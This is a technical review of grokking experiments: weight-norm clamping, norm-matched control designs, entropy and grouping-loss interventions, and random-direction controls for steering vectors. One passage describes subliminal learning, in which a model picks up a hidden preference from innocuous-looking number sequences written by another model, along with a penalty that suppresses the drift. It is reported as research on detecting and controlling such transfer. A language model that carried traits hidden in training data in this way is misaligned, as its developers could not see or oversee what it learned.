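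|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (ρ = 0.85) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (ρ = 1.00) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (ρ = 1.15) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (ρ = 1.30) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at each of these clamped norms, which rules out a threshold at w_c. Most seeds grokked even at 30% above w_c, although networks clamped there had seemed never to grok in earlier runs limited to 20,000 steps.

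Truong and colleagues summarize the relationship as a delay law,

T ∝ exp(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5.

For example, raising ρ from 1.00 to 1.15 should multiply the grokking time by exp(7.5 × 0.15) ≈ 3.1. This would increase it from 4,077 steps to about 12,600, and the measured median was 13,426. Under this law, the time doubles whenever the norm rises by about 9% of w_c, or five units here. At ρ = 1.30 the law predicts 38,700 steps, well above the measured 27,925.

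A finer sweep at the lowest learning rate supports the exponential shape up to ρ = 1.25, with α = 7.64 (95% interval 7.47 to 7.81). Truong and colleagues also repeated the experiment at four moduli between 41 and 71 and found exponents from 7.07 to 7.92, which they treat as one shared value. Truong's later fits cover a wider range of moduli and, converted to the same units, give 7.6 at modulus 59 and 6.2 at modulus 97. Raising ρ from 1.00 to 1.15 slowed grokking 3.4-fold at both moduli, so the difference comes from lower norms, where the curve is flatter.

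The law is also less accurate at high learning rates. At η = 0.008, the first increase of 0.15 in ρ multiplies the time by 2.1 and the next by 6.4, whereas an exponential would give the same factor twice. Truong and colleagues report R² above 0.99 for separate fits at each learning rate, but the medians in their table give about 0.95 at η = 0.008. The direction and rough size of the effect are therefore more reliable than the exact formula.

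Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, found the same direction of effect in a small transformer without layer normalization, clamped at norms from 35 to 70 with three seeds per value. Above a norm of about 45, every ten extra units slowed grokking roughly 31-fold, and at 20 units above that point no run grokked within 50,000 passes over the data. Truong and colleagues found that the median time in another transformer without layer normalization rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. The exponent per unit of norm is about 0.34 in Howe's transformer, 0.42 in Truong and colleagues' transformer and 0.14 in the two-layer network.

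### The norm or the effective learning rate

A higher norm might delay grokking only because AdamW's steps change the direction of larger weights more slowly. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, measure this with the effective learning rate. For Adam-type optimizers it is η / ‖θ‖, and the measure is exact for networks whose outputs stay the same when all the weights grow by a common factor. (For plain gradient descent in such networks it is η / ‖θ‖², because the gradient also shrinks as the weights grow.)

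The table shows that the effective learning rate alone does not set the grokking time. From the lowest to the highest clamp, the norm rises 1.53-fold, so at a given η the effective learning rate falls by the same factor. But the grokking time rises 19-fold at η = 0.001 and by more at the other learning rates. Raising η eightfold at a fixed norm shortens the time only 1.7-fold to 3.2-fold. A network with norm 71.0 and η = 0.008 has about five times the effective learning rate of one with norm 46.4 and η = 0.001, yet it takes 16,893 steps to grok instead of 1,492.

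Lyle and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 117 and reached a different conclusion. A transformer without layer normalization generalized quickly across seeds when they periodically rescaled its weights to their initial norm. Networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to do the same, and their results depended more on the learning rate than on weight decay. They inferred that the effective learning rate, rather than the norm on its own, is responsible for grokking. But rescaling both stops the norm from growing and keeps the effective learning rate from falling. Their experiment cannot separate these two effects because they did not compare several fixed norms.

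The learning rate may matter more than it appears to in the clamp table, which includes no value below 0.001. In one of Lyle and colleagues' later experiments, with weight rescaling and layer normalization, raising the learning rate to 0.01 triggered grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did not. A very low effective learning rate could therefore prevent grokking within any practical amount of training, even if the effective learning rate explains little of the difference between the clamped arms.

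### Why a single rescaling washes out

Truong and colleagues also rescaled the weights once, to a norm between 0.70 and 1.30 times w_c, and then let training continue freely. The grokking time stayed within about 15% of the control, but holding the norm continuously between 0.90 and 1.15 times w_c changed it 7.3-fold.

The rate of weight decay explains much of the contrast. With ηλ = 0.001, decay alone removes a 30% excess in the norm in ln(1.3) / 0.001 ≈ 260 steps, a small part of a wait of several thousand. Rescaling downward is also temporary, because the norm rises back toward its usual path. Without the clamp, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the norm, both in the *Omnigrok* formula and in the earlier theory by Truong and colleagues. The exponential law from Truong and colleagues applies when the clamp stops the norm from shrinking. A 30% higher norm then adds about 24,000 steps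 to the wait, because the excess never decays.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues both started a network at a small norm and held it there. When Truong and colleagues started at a small norm without holding it, the norm drifted back toward w_c and the network grokked at about the usual time. Holding the norm low, rather than starting it low, therefore probably removed the delay in *Omnigrok*.

Temporary changes to the norm can still have some effect. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong gave one partly trained network the norm of another, and the first network's grokking delay moved on average about 30% of the way toward the second's. The shift had the expected sign in 19 of 20 pairs. Changing the norm of a single group of layers had no such effect.

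The timing of a temporary change matters as well. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, saved the full training state at many points on the plateau before generalization. From each point they started new runs in which they briefly strengthened or weakened weight decay, then restored the original setting. Early pulses shifted the grokking time in no consistent order. With later pulses, applied while test accuracy was still at chance, the network generalized sooner the stronger the decay was. In the main task, the weight norm of the undisturbed run stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, so a drop in the norm cannot easily explain why the network became responsive to the pulses. A one-time rescaling might likewise have more effect at some points than at others.

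### Clamping compared with changing weight decay

Holding the norm low resembles stronger weight decay, which also speeds up grokking. To compare the two, Truong and colleagues trained unclamped networks with weight decay of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 and plotted each network's grokking time against its norm when it grokked. Networks clamped below w_c fell on the same curve. Clamping gave no speed-up beyond what stronger decay could give, and Truong and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

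That overlap is expected if weight decay speeds up grokking by lowering the norm, since a clamp and a stronger decay that produce the same norm should then produce similar grokking times. It is some evidence that, at low norms, the effect does not depend on how the norm was lowered. But the overlap would also appear if both methods sped up grokking by discarding memorized detail, so it does not show which mechanism is responsible.

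Networks clamped above w_c were slower than any network on the curve. Stronger weight decay cannot reproduce them because it lowers the norm. Truong and colleagues therefore conclude that no setting of weight decay reaches these slow, high-norm states, but they did not include weight decay below 1 in this comparison. In their other runs, free networks with weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, close to the 62.8 of the networks clamped at ρ = 1.15. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, those free networks would need very roughly 16,000 steps, not far from the clamped networks' 13,426. So weaker decay may well reproduce the clamp at ρ = 1.15. Truong and colleagues' conclusion is more plausible at ρ = 1.30, where the norm of 71 is higher than in any of these free runs.

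Either way, the comparison between clamped arms is still valid. The arms use the same weight decay, which the clamp nearly cancels, yet their grokking times differ greatly.

### Separating the held norm from the act of rescaling

The clamp interferes with training after every step, and that interference might cause the delay regardless of which norm the clamp maintains. A clamp at ρ = 1.00 partly controls for this, because it rescales the weights just as often, and Truong and colleagues report that the network groks at about the same time as in free training. But maintaining an unnaturally high norm could disrupt training more than maintaining a natural one.

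Truong tested the objection by training each network freely for 800 steps, past memorization but before grokking, and then continuing from the saved state in four ways. The table gives the median number of further steps to grokking over 12 seeds. N₀ is the weight norm at step 800.

| Continuation | Modulus 59 | Modulus 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp at N₀ / 1.15 | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| No clamp | 4,225 | 1,950 |
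| Clamp at N₀ | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Clamp at 1.15 N₀ | 24,162 | 21,600 |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both arms start from the same weights and undergo the same kind of rescaling. The arm with the higher norm took 3.36 times as long to generalize at modulus 59 and 3.27 times as long at modulus 97. The times rose with the held norm in all 12 seeds at both moduli. Clamping at a lower norm sped up grokking, so repeated rescaling does not always cause a delay. The initial jump to the new norm is also unlikely to explain the differences, since a single rescaling has little lasting effect. The unclamped network was faster than the one held at N₀ because its norm kept falling.

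This is strong evidence that the delay depends on the norm at which the weights are clamped. It does not separate the norm from quantities that change with it, such as the logit scale, which Truong and colleagues varied in another experiment. In their clamping runs, the balance between layers drifted about as much as in free training, so a frozen balance does not explain the delay. But the way the norm is divided between layers also matters, because the grokking time changed by up to 2.2-fold when they kept the total norm fixed and shifted some of it between the embedding and the output layer.

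### Numerical precision and very low norms

At high norms, rounding errors complicate the result. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. If the correct answer's logit is more than about 16 above a single competitor's, adding the competitor's exponential to the correct answer's does not change the rounded sum. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1 and its loss exactly 0. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this softmax collapse.

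Truong repeated two clamped arms in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits. At ρ = 1.15 the median grokking times were similar, at 12,160 steps in 64-bit and 12,750 in 32-bit. At ρ = 1.25 the 32-bit networks grokked after about 25,400 steps, with softmax collapse on 31% of training examples, but the 64-bit networks had not grokked by step 60,000. Truong therefore fits the law only up to ρ = 1.15. It is surprising that the 32-bit networks grokked sooner, because Prieto and colleagues found that collapse stops networks from generalizing when they train without regularization.

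Rounding errors may therefore have produced the shorter-than-predicted times at ρ = 1.30, which Truong and colleagues describe as a levelling-off of the delay law. They may also have affected the highest arm in the split-run experiment. That arm took about 25,000 steps to grok at modulus 59, including the first 800, which suggests a norm close to the one where the two precisions disagreed. More precise arithmetic would probably have widened the gap between the arms, which would strengthen the evidence that a high norm delays grokking. But it would weaken the claim that networks grok at any norm, because it is unclear whether networks held far above w_c would ever grok without rounding errors.

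At modulus 31, a network held at a norm of 34 (0.85 times w_c) memorized its training data but did not grok within the budget. The network seems to need some minimum norm to represent the solution, so lowering the norm helps only down to a point.

### Layer normalization and sparse parity

Layer normalization weakens the total norm's effect because it breaks the link between the size of earlier weights and the size of the logits. In a transformer with layer normalization, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as the amount of training data changed, while the norm of the unembedding, the final layer that turns internal signals into logits, varied by only 3–5%. Holding the unembedding above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most about twofold, and clamping an earlier part of the network had a comparable effect. When they removed layer normalization,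 the total norm again had the strong effect described above.

The position of the normalization matters. Howe used a transformer with layer normalization inside the network but none just before the unembedding, so the total norm could still affect the logits. An added training signal had inflated the norm and stopped some of these networks from grokking within the training budget. Clamping the total norm restored grokking in all five runs, as did clamping only the norm of the unembedding.

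Clamping the norm can also harm a network that needs to change it. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization to their transformer and kept rescaling its weights, the network failed to generalize. They attribute this to large inputs to the attention layer, which concentrate attention on a few positions and make the attention pattern hard to adjust. An unclamped network can compensate by shrinking the relevant weights, but the clamp prevents this. Applying weight decay to the scale parameters of the normalization layers restored generalization. Without that test, readers might have mistaken the failure for evidence about the norm itself.

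The results transfer only partly to sparse parity, a task in which the network must find the few relevant bits in a longer string and report whether an odd or even number of them are 1. Not every version of the task delays generalization, but the one Truong and colleagues used does. Weight decay again determined the norm at grokking, and a fourfold change in learning rate moved that norm by only about 3%. Unlike in modular addition, the amount of training data also changed the norm. Networks clamped at high norms behaved like unclamped networks with weak decay, so the clamp revealed no slow states that weight decay could not reach. Truong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sparse parity has general solutions at many norms, while modular addition has essentially one kind of solution at a particular scale.

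### Grokking while the norm rises

Several studies have found grokking without a falling norm. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with no weight decay, and it grokked as its norm increased. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, saw the same on modular addition and subtraction with the Adam optimizer. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) contains a theorem that guarantees grokking under assumptions that do not include weight decay.

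Prieto and colleagues produced grokking without regularization by changing the function that turns logits into probabilities. Their replacement for the softmax, StableMax, uses

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 − x) if x < 0

in place of the exponential, then divides by the sum as usual. Because s grows only linearly, large logits no longer cause numerical collapse so easily. In a setting where networks with the ordinary softmax stayed at chance on modular addition, networks with StableMax grokked while their norm rose substantially.

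Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and made its weight norm rise by subtracting a small multiple of the squared norm from the loss. The network still grokked, and Golechha concluded that the norm is not the cause. Truong and colleagues cite this as grokking without weight decay, but Golechha's settings include AdamW with weight decay of 0.01. The experiment is therefore evidence that grokking doesn't need a falling norm, but it doesn't show that grokking can happen without weight decay.

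Other kinds of regularization can replace weight decay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with penalties that favour sparse weights or low-rank weight matrices. They proved, under assumptions about the starting point, that with a penalty of strength β and a learning rate η, a second phase of training lasts on the order of 1 / (ηβ) steps. If the penalty favours a solution that generalizes, this phase is the grokking delay. Consistent with this result, their networks took longer to generalize when the penalty was weaker. With the sparsity penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose even as the network generalized.

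These results show that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking. They leave open whether the norm affects when grokking happens, because none of these experiments held the norm at different values and compared the grokking times. The clamp experiments also do not explain the delays in these settings. When the norm rises throughout training, as in the networks with a sparsity penalty, the delay cannot be the time the norm takes to fall to w_c.

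## Controls that match the norm while something else is changed

In a clamp experiment, the researcher varies the weight norm and keeps the other settings the same. In a norm-matched control, the researcher changes something else, such as the network's internal representations, and keeps the norm where it would have been without the change. This control is useful when a treatment alters both the grokking time and the norm, because the change in norm might explain the change in grokking time. In an early version from 2023, Minegishi and colleagues cut sparse subnetworks out of networks that had grokked, retrained them from the start, and compared them with dense networks of the same weight norm. The subnetworks generalized much sooner, so a smaller norm could not fully explain their speed.

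### The argument and what it needs

Suppose a treatment A changes some quantity X. The case against the norm then runs as follows.

1. Treatment A changes X, the norm and the grokking time.
2. In a second arm, the researcher applies A but holds the norm at its baseline value, and X still changes.
3. The grokking time in this arm still differs from the baseline.
4. Therefore the norm did not carry all of A's effect.

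To show that A changes the norm, the researcher has to record the norm in treated and untreated runs. If A hardly changes it, there is almost no difference for matching to remove, so the control serves no purpose.

The norm changes during training, so the control has to match the baseline norm throughout the run. One method is to record the norm of an untreated run at every step and rescale the weights of a treated run with the same seed to that value. If A delays grokking, however, the treated run has to match the norm of a network that has already generalized while it is still on its plateau. The researcher also has to measure X in the matched arm, because rescaling could undo part of A's effect on X. Even when the total norms match, the norms of individual layers and the scale of the logits can differ.

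The rescaling itself could cause the remaining difference in grokking time. Rescaling an untreated run to the norm of another untreated run with a different seed can test this. The run's own recorded norm would not work as the target, because every scaling factor would be 1.

Even if all of this holds, matching the norm rules out only the norm as a rival explanation. A may have other side effects, and the researcher has to show that none of them affects the grokking time before crediting X with the remaining effect.

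### The full two-by-two design

Studies often compare three arms: ordinary training, the treatment, and the treatment at the baseline norm. The complete design adds a fourth, in which the researcher leaves X unchanged but imposes the norm of a treated run. In the table, T is the grokking time. Its first subscript is 1 if the run receives A, and its second is 1 if the run has the norm that A produces.

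| | Norm of an untreated run | Norm of a treated run |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | T₀₀: ordinary training | T₀₁: rescaling only |
| With A | T₁₀: treatment at matched norm | T₁₁: ordinary treatment |

The total effect of the treatment splits into two parts:

T₁₁ − T₀₀ = (T₁₀ − T₀₀) + (T₁₁ − T₁₀)

The first bracket is the effect of A at the ordinary norm. The second is the effect of changing the norm when A is present, which may differ from the effect of changing it when A is absent, T₀₁ − T₀₀. Detecting this difference requires the fourth arm.

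Using fewer arms can mislead. Suppose A by itself halves the grokking time but also raises the norm, which doubles the time. If T₀₀ is 10,000 steps, the treated network also takes 10,000, and comparing only these two would suggest that A does nothing. The matched arm takes 5,000 steps and the rescaling-only arm takes 20,000, which reveals two large effects in opposite directions. Ratios also suit grokking times better than differences. In this example, the change in norm adds 10,000 steps without A and 5,000 with it, but it doubles the time in both cases.

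### Mixing representations to keep entropy high

In their entropy study, Truong and colleagues used three of these four arms to argue that a fall in spectral entropy, rather than the norm, drives grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with 20% of the pairs as training data. Every 200 steps they passed 512 fixed training examples through the network and recorded the vector of d = 128 numbers that enters the output layer for each one. From these vectors they computed a covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d measure how much the vectors vary along each of its main directions. With pₖ = λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ as the share of direction k, the normalized spectral entropy is

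H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ / log d.

If m directions share the variation equally and the rest have none, H = log m / log d. The fall in H from about 0.78 at the start of training to the proposed threshold of 0.61 is therefore comparable to going from 44 equally used directions to 19.

To keep the entropy from falling, Truong and colleagues blended each example's vector z with that of its neighbour in the batch before computing the loss:

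z̃ᵢ = 0.9 zᵢ + 0.1 zᵢ₊₁.

In the norm-matched arm, they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the baseline runs.

| Arm | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing at the baseline norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The table shows that mixing slows grokking even when the total norm follows its usual path, so mixing probably doesn't cause the delay by changing that norm. This is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that entropy collapse is the "proximate driver" of the delay.

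But matching the norm made the delay longer, from about 5,060 steps to 8,304. (The study gives the first figure as 5,020, which does not quite match its own means.) If the norm played no part, the two delays should be equal, apart from chance differences between seeds. Taken at face value, the change in norm under mixing shortened the delay by about 3,200 steps. Mixing may have left the weights a little smaller than usual. Matching would then have raised the norm, which slows grokking according to the clamp experiments. A small increase could be enough. In the clamped transformers without layer normalization, less than half a unit of extra norm would lengthen the grokking time by 17%, the difference between the two mixing arms. Alternatively, the constant rescaling may have slowed the network by itself. An arm with rescaling and no mixing would help to decide between these explanations, but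 the study has none.

### Whether mixing acts through entropy

Mixing also affects the entropy indirectly. If neighbours in a batch are unrelated, the covariance matrix of the blended vectors is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the original. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the shares pₖ and the entropy stay the same. Mixing can therefore raise the entropy only through the way the network adapts to it over many steps. The intervention changes the training problem and does not set the entropy itself, although Truong and colleagues describe it as setting the representation to a value of their choosing.

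If the output layer is linear, mixing gives each example 90% of its own logits and 10% of its neighbour's. If two neighbours have different answers, and each has a logit of m for its own answer and zero for the rest, mixing cuts the correct answer's lead over the neighbour's answer from m to 0.8m. This also changes the loss and its gradient at every step, whatever happens to the entropy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure side effects, which they say could include changes in the gradients, AdamW's running averages and the attention softmax.

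It is also unclear whether mixing prevented the collapse or only postponed it. Truong and colleagues report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten of these networks grokked. If the entropy stayed above the threshold, the networks generalized without the collapse that Truong and colleagues call necessary. If it eventually fell, mixing slowed both the collapse and generalization, as would happen if both resulted from the same slow process. The second reading seems more likely, because they explain the two norm-matched runs that never grokked by saying that the entropy failed to cross the threshold in time, which implies that it crossed in the other 28.

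The shared process may be the construction of the circuit that represents numbers as waves. In five further runs, Truong and colleagues measured how closely the main directions of the representation matched such waves. Before grokking, this match and the entropy had an average correlation of −0.82. They describe the two as summaries of one underlying change, and say they could not design a clean experiment to separate them. If the entropy only reflects the circuit's growth, keeping the entropy high by other means should not delay grokking.

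Entropy collapse is also not sufficient for grokking, because a network can concentrate its representation in a few directions that are useless for the task. On addition modulo 41, the entropy of the plain network without attention fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but the network had not grokked after 80,000 steps, and its match with waves never exceeded about 0.05. A transformer on the same task grokked at about step 1,600. Truong and colleagues suggest that attention makes the difference by favouring wave-like representations, but this cannot be a general rule, because the two-layer networks in the clamp experiments grokked without attention.

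Truong and colleagues called their evidence causal in earlier versions of the study, but in the current version, including its title, they call it interventional. They explain that a fully causal claim would require randomized changes to the entropy, with explicit control of everything else that varies during training. However, in one proposition they still call entropy collapse the "primary causal driver of generalisation".

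### Teaching the network which examples belong together

Howe changed the representations in a more specific way, by adding a second term to the loss that rewards the network for giving similar representations to examples in the same group:

L = L_CE + λ L_group

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy and λ sets the strength of the new term. The group term compares the directions of the representation vectors. It falls when an example points the same way as members of its own group and away from the others. Howe kept the form of the loss the same and varied only the groups.

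- In the true grouping, pairs belong together if they have the same sum modulo 97. The pairs (60, 50) and (10, 3) share a group because both sums leave a remainder of 13.
- In the sibling grouping, pairs belong together if they have the same difference modulo 97. This is a regular pattern that a network can learn, but it is the wrong one for addition.
- In the random grouping, the group sizes are the same as in the true grouping, but the members have nothing in common. A network can satisfy this loss only by memorizing who belongs where.

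The true grouping gives the network no new labels, because the sum is already the answer it has to learn, but the added loss raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To check whether the norm explained the results, Howe recorded the norm of each true-grouping run after every pass over the data. Howe then did plain training runs with the same seed and data split, rescaling all the weights at each step to follow the recorded norm. The entropy study lacks this rescaling-only arm.

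| Arm | Runs that grokked within 50,000 passes | Fastest run (passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| True grouping | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Sibling grouping | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Random grouping | 0 of 20 | none |
| Plain training at the replayed norm | 0 of 15 | none |

The random grouping is a demanding control because it has the same loss, strength and group sizes as the true one. Grokking occurred in 22 of 30 runs with the true grouping and in none of the 20 with random groups, but this difference mostly reflects the harm random groups do. At the highest strength, they even delayed memorization to between 10,000 and 15,000 passes. Every run with plain training grokked, so the true grouping did not make grokking more likely. The evidence that it made grokking faster is mixed. At λ = 1, six of ten runs grokked sooner than plain training with the same seed, and the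 best was 2.75 times as fast, but two did not grok in time.

The success of the sibling grouping narrows down what matters about the content. For waves of any frequency ω,

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb
cos ω(a − b) = cos ωa cos ωb + sin ωa sin ωb.

Sums and differences need the same four waves and differ only in one sign, so a network that learns to group pairs by their difference builds most of the parts it needs for addition. This is consistent with the sibling runs, nearly all of which grokked, but typically no faster. In a companion experiment that Howe cites, the groups followed bands of magnitude, a pattern that is learnable but does not suit waves, and only one of 15 runs generalized.

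### What the replayed norm rules out

None of the 15 plain runs at the replayed norm generalized. Their logits grew to around 10,000, the softmax saturated, and the wave pattern never developed. One of these failed runs followed the norm of a run that had grokked after 9,800 passes, twice as fast as plain training with the same seed. So the rise in norm cannot explain why some true-grouping runs were fast, because plain networks with the same norm should then have been fast too.

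This result rules out the norm only as a source of the benefit, though Howe concludes that it rules out the norm as the mediator of the effect. A high norm was clearly harmful in plain training, so the added loss may have helped the network in one way while hurting it through the norm. Howe makes this point too, explaining that some networks form the right structure before the growing norm saturates their outputs and others do not.

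Further runs tested that account by keeping the true-grouping loss and removing the rise in norm. One arm matched the network's norm to that of the plain run with the same seed. With the other results, this completes the two-by-two design. The speeds are medians at λ = 1, relative to plain training with the same seed. The failed replays cover all three strengths.

| | Norm of plain training | Norm raised by the added loss |
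|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 10 of 10 grokked | 0 of 15 grokked |
| True-grouping loss added | 10 of 10 grokked, 6.6 times as fast | 8 of 10 grokked, 1.25 times as fast |

With the norm held at its ordinary level, the added loss made grokking 6.6 times as fast. Letting the norm rise removed most of that gain, and it stopped plain training from grokking at all. So part of the added loss's effect does act through the norm, and that part slows grokking. Without control of the norm, the added loss would have shown only a small and unreliable gain.

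Clamping the norm at 45 worked even better. All ten runs grokked, at a median of 8.6 times the speed of plain training, and the fastest took 850 passes. Howe calls this clamp "standalone" because it needs no recorded baseline run. The true-grouping loss was still on, so the speedup combines the effects of that loss and the low norm. The comparison does not include plain training with a clamp at 45, which would show how much the low norm contributes by itself.

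The replay also did not reproduce the treated networks' outputs. With the true or random grouping, the network typically gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.6 to 0.7 on average, even at a high norm. Plain networks at the replayed norm gave more than 0.99. The added loss evidently kept the outputs from saturating, so the same total norm did less harm. The 15 failures therefore overstate the damage that the norm did in the treated runs, most of which still grokked. Avoiding saturation is not enough for generalization, since the random grouping also prevented it and none of those networks generalized.

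The held norm doesn't fully determine the speed either. In another arm, Howe adjusted λ during training to keep the norm down. The median norm was 57, almost the same as the 56 in the replay of the plain norm, but grokking was only 2.8 times as fast as in plain training, compared with 6.6 times in the replay. Lowering λ weakens the useful signal as well as the norm, which probably explains much of the gap.

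### Random directions as controls

Some treatments shift a network's internal signals or outputs in one chosen direction. Any large enough shift might have the same effect, so researchers compare the treatment with an equally large shift in a random direction. The two arms then differ mainly in direction.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, applied this idea during the training of language models. In subliminal learning, a model with instructions to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, then names owls more often when someone asks about its favourite animal, although the data never mention them. To follow the change, they scored a fixed set of answers about owls and other animals. They combined the scores into one coordinate, chosen so that owl-loving instructions raise it in the original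 model. If δ is how far this coordinate has moved since training began, they added the penalty

λ [max(0, δ − τ)² + max(0, −δ − τ)²]

to the loss. It is zero while δ stays between −τ and τ and grows steeply outside that band.

Two control arms applied the same kind of penalty to other directions. One direction was random and orthogonal to the owl direction, and the other was constructed from shuffled animal labels. The figures are means over three seeds for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which names owls 1.1% of the time before training.

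| Training | Movement along the owl direction | Answers naming owls |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.32 | 15.4% |
| Owl direction penalized | 0.01 | 2.0% |
| Random orthogonal direction penalized | 3.85 | 13.0% |
| Shuffled-label direction penalized | 1.91 | 2.6% |

Penalizing the random direction hardly reduced the preference for owls, which suggests that the penalty does not work merely by interfering with training. This control still had an effect, since it cut movement along the owl direction by more than half. Penalizing the shuffled-label direction removed almost all of the preference, which counts against the idea that the owl direction is special. Liu and colleagues accept this and limit their claim of specificity mainly to the internal coordinate.

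With only three seeds, the difference between 13.0% and 15.4% could easily be due to chance. Other sets of runs without the penalty in the same study averaged 19.5% and 30.7%. The comparison also depends on how much each penalty constrained training. If ordinary training barely moves the model along a random direction, a penalty on that direction has little effect. The behaviour would then persist even if a stronger constraint in any direction would have suppressed it.

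### Entropy as a correlate in a trained network

*Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) used stronger matched controls on trained networks and found that a spectral entropy was correlated with the outcome but did not cause it. The study examined two models that reconstruct a three-dimensional surface from a few points on it, starting from random noise and refining it over several steps. Moving the points very slightly along the surface can break the output into hundreds of pieces. The researchers copied internal signals from successful runs into failing ones and traced the failure in one model, WaLa, to a single signal, Y, in an early layer at the first refinement step. Replacing Y with its value from a successful run keeps the surface whole.

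They then asked which property of Y mattered. The entropy of its singular values, the matrix counterpart of the entropy in the grokking study, was an obvious candidate. This entropy rose smoothly as the input moved toward the failure, and it stayed at a healthy level when they replaced Y.

To test whether direction mattered instead, they found the twenty main directions in which Y differs between healthy and failing runs, and removed Y's component along them. This restored the surface with every seed they tried. Four other changes of matched size failed across thousands of runs:

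- removing a random set of directions orthogonal to those twenty
- shrinking Y as a whole
- adding random noise
- removing Y's own largest components.

These controls pushed the entropy both above and below its value in the rescued runs without repairing the surface. Removing the twenty directions repaired the surface and left the entropy almost unchanged. The entropy and the outcome could therefore each change without the other. The mixing experiment on grokking showed neither kind of separation.

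The practical remedy from the same study shows how easily a weaker test could have misled. Because the twenty directions are known only after comparing a failing run with a healthy one, Plattner and colleagues designed a method that needs only the failing run. It replaces each singular value σᵢ of Y with

σᵢ′ = σᵢ^γ / σ₁^(γ−1)

where σ₁ is the largest. With γ = 2, a value at half the largest drops to a quarter of it. This lowers the entropy, and with γ = 100 it repaired 910 of 926 failures on a set of scanned household objects. Without the matched controls, this would look like strong evidence that high entropy causes the failure.

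Their evidence for the importance of Y is also one-sided, because putting a failing run's Y into a healthy run did not break the surface. An unhealthy Y is therefore not sufficient for failure. These networks were also no longer learning. A network in training can adapt to an intervention over thousands of steps, so the same controls would be harder to interpret in a grokking experiment.

### Equal norm is not equal disruption

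Matching the size of two changes does not ensure that they disturb the network equally. A network may react strongly to a small push in one direction and ignore a large push in another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, express this for activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a language model's internal signals while it runs. For a small push of size c along a direction v of length 1, the change in the model's output probabilities is approximately

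κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv.

Here κ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for one direction and 0.01 for another, a push of the same size produces 400 times as much KL divergence in the first direction as in the second. The push in the second direction must be 20 times as large to cause the same change.

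Random vectors of matched norm can be a weak control because the model's outputs may be sensitive to only a few directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to all of them. A steering vector could therefore have a larger effect than random vectors of the same norm just because it disrupts the model more, even if it is unrelated to the intended behaviour.

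*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used both kinds of matching. It tested steering vectors for seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four language models, with 109 combinations of model, vector and strength. Two of the controls for each combination were random vectors of the same norm and vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels. The third was random vectors scaled until they changed the model's outputs on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did, to within 10%. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the average for each control was close to zero. Their effect was therefore not just a by-product of disrupting the model.

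However, the averages make the controls look weaker than they are. Random vectors and vectors with shuffled labels are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so their effects tend to cancel in the average even if each one is large. Counting how often a single control vector matches the real one is more informative. Raj made that comparison too but treated it as descriptive, because 20 draws per control are too few for a reliable test.

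For one behaviour in one model, Luo and colleagues drew 320 purely random vectors and 320 vectors with shuffled labels, all with nearly the same effect on unrelated outputs. The real vector changed the behaviour score by 4.23. None of the purely random vectors changed it that much, but 5% changed it by more than 2.35, over half the real vector's effect. Four of the vectors with shuffled labels changed it by at least 4.23.

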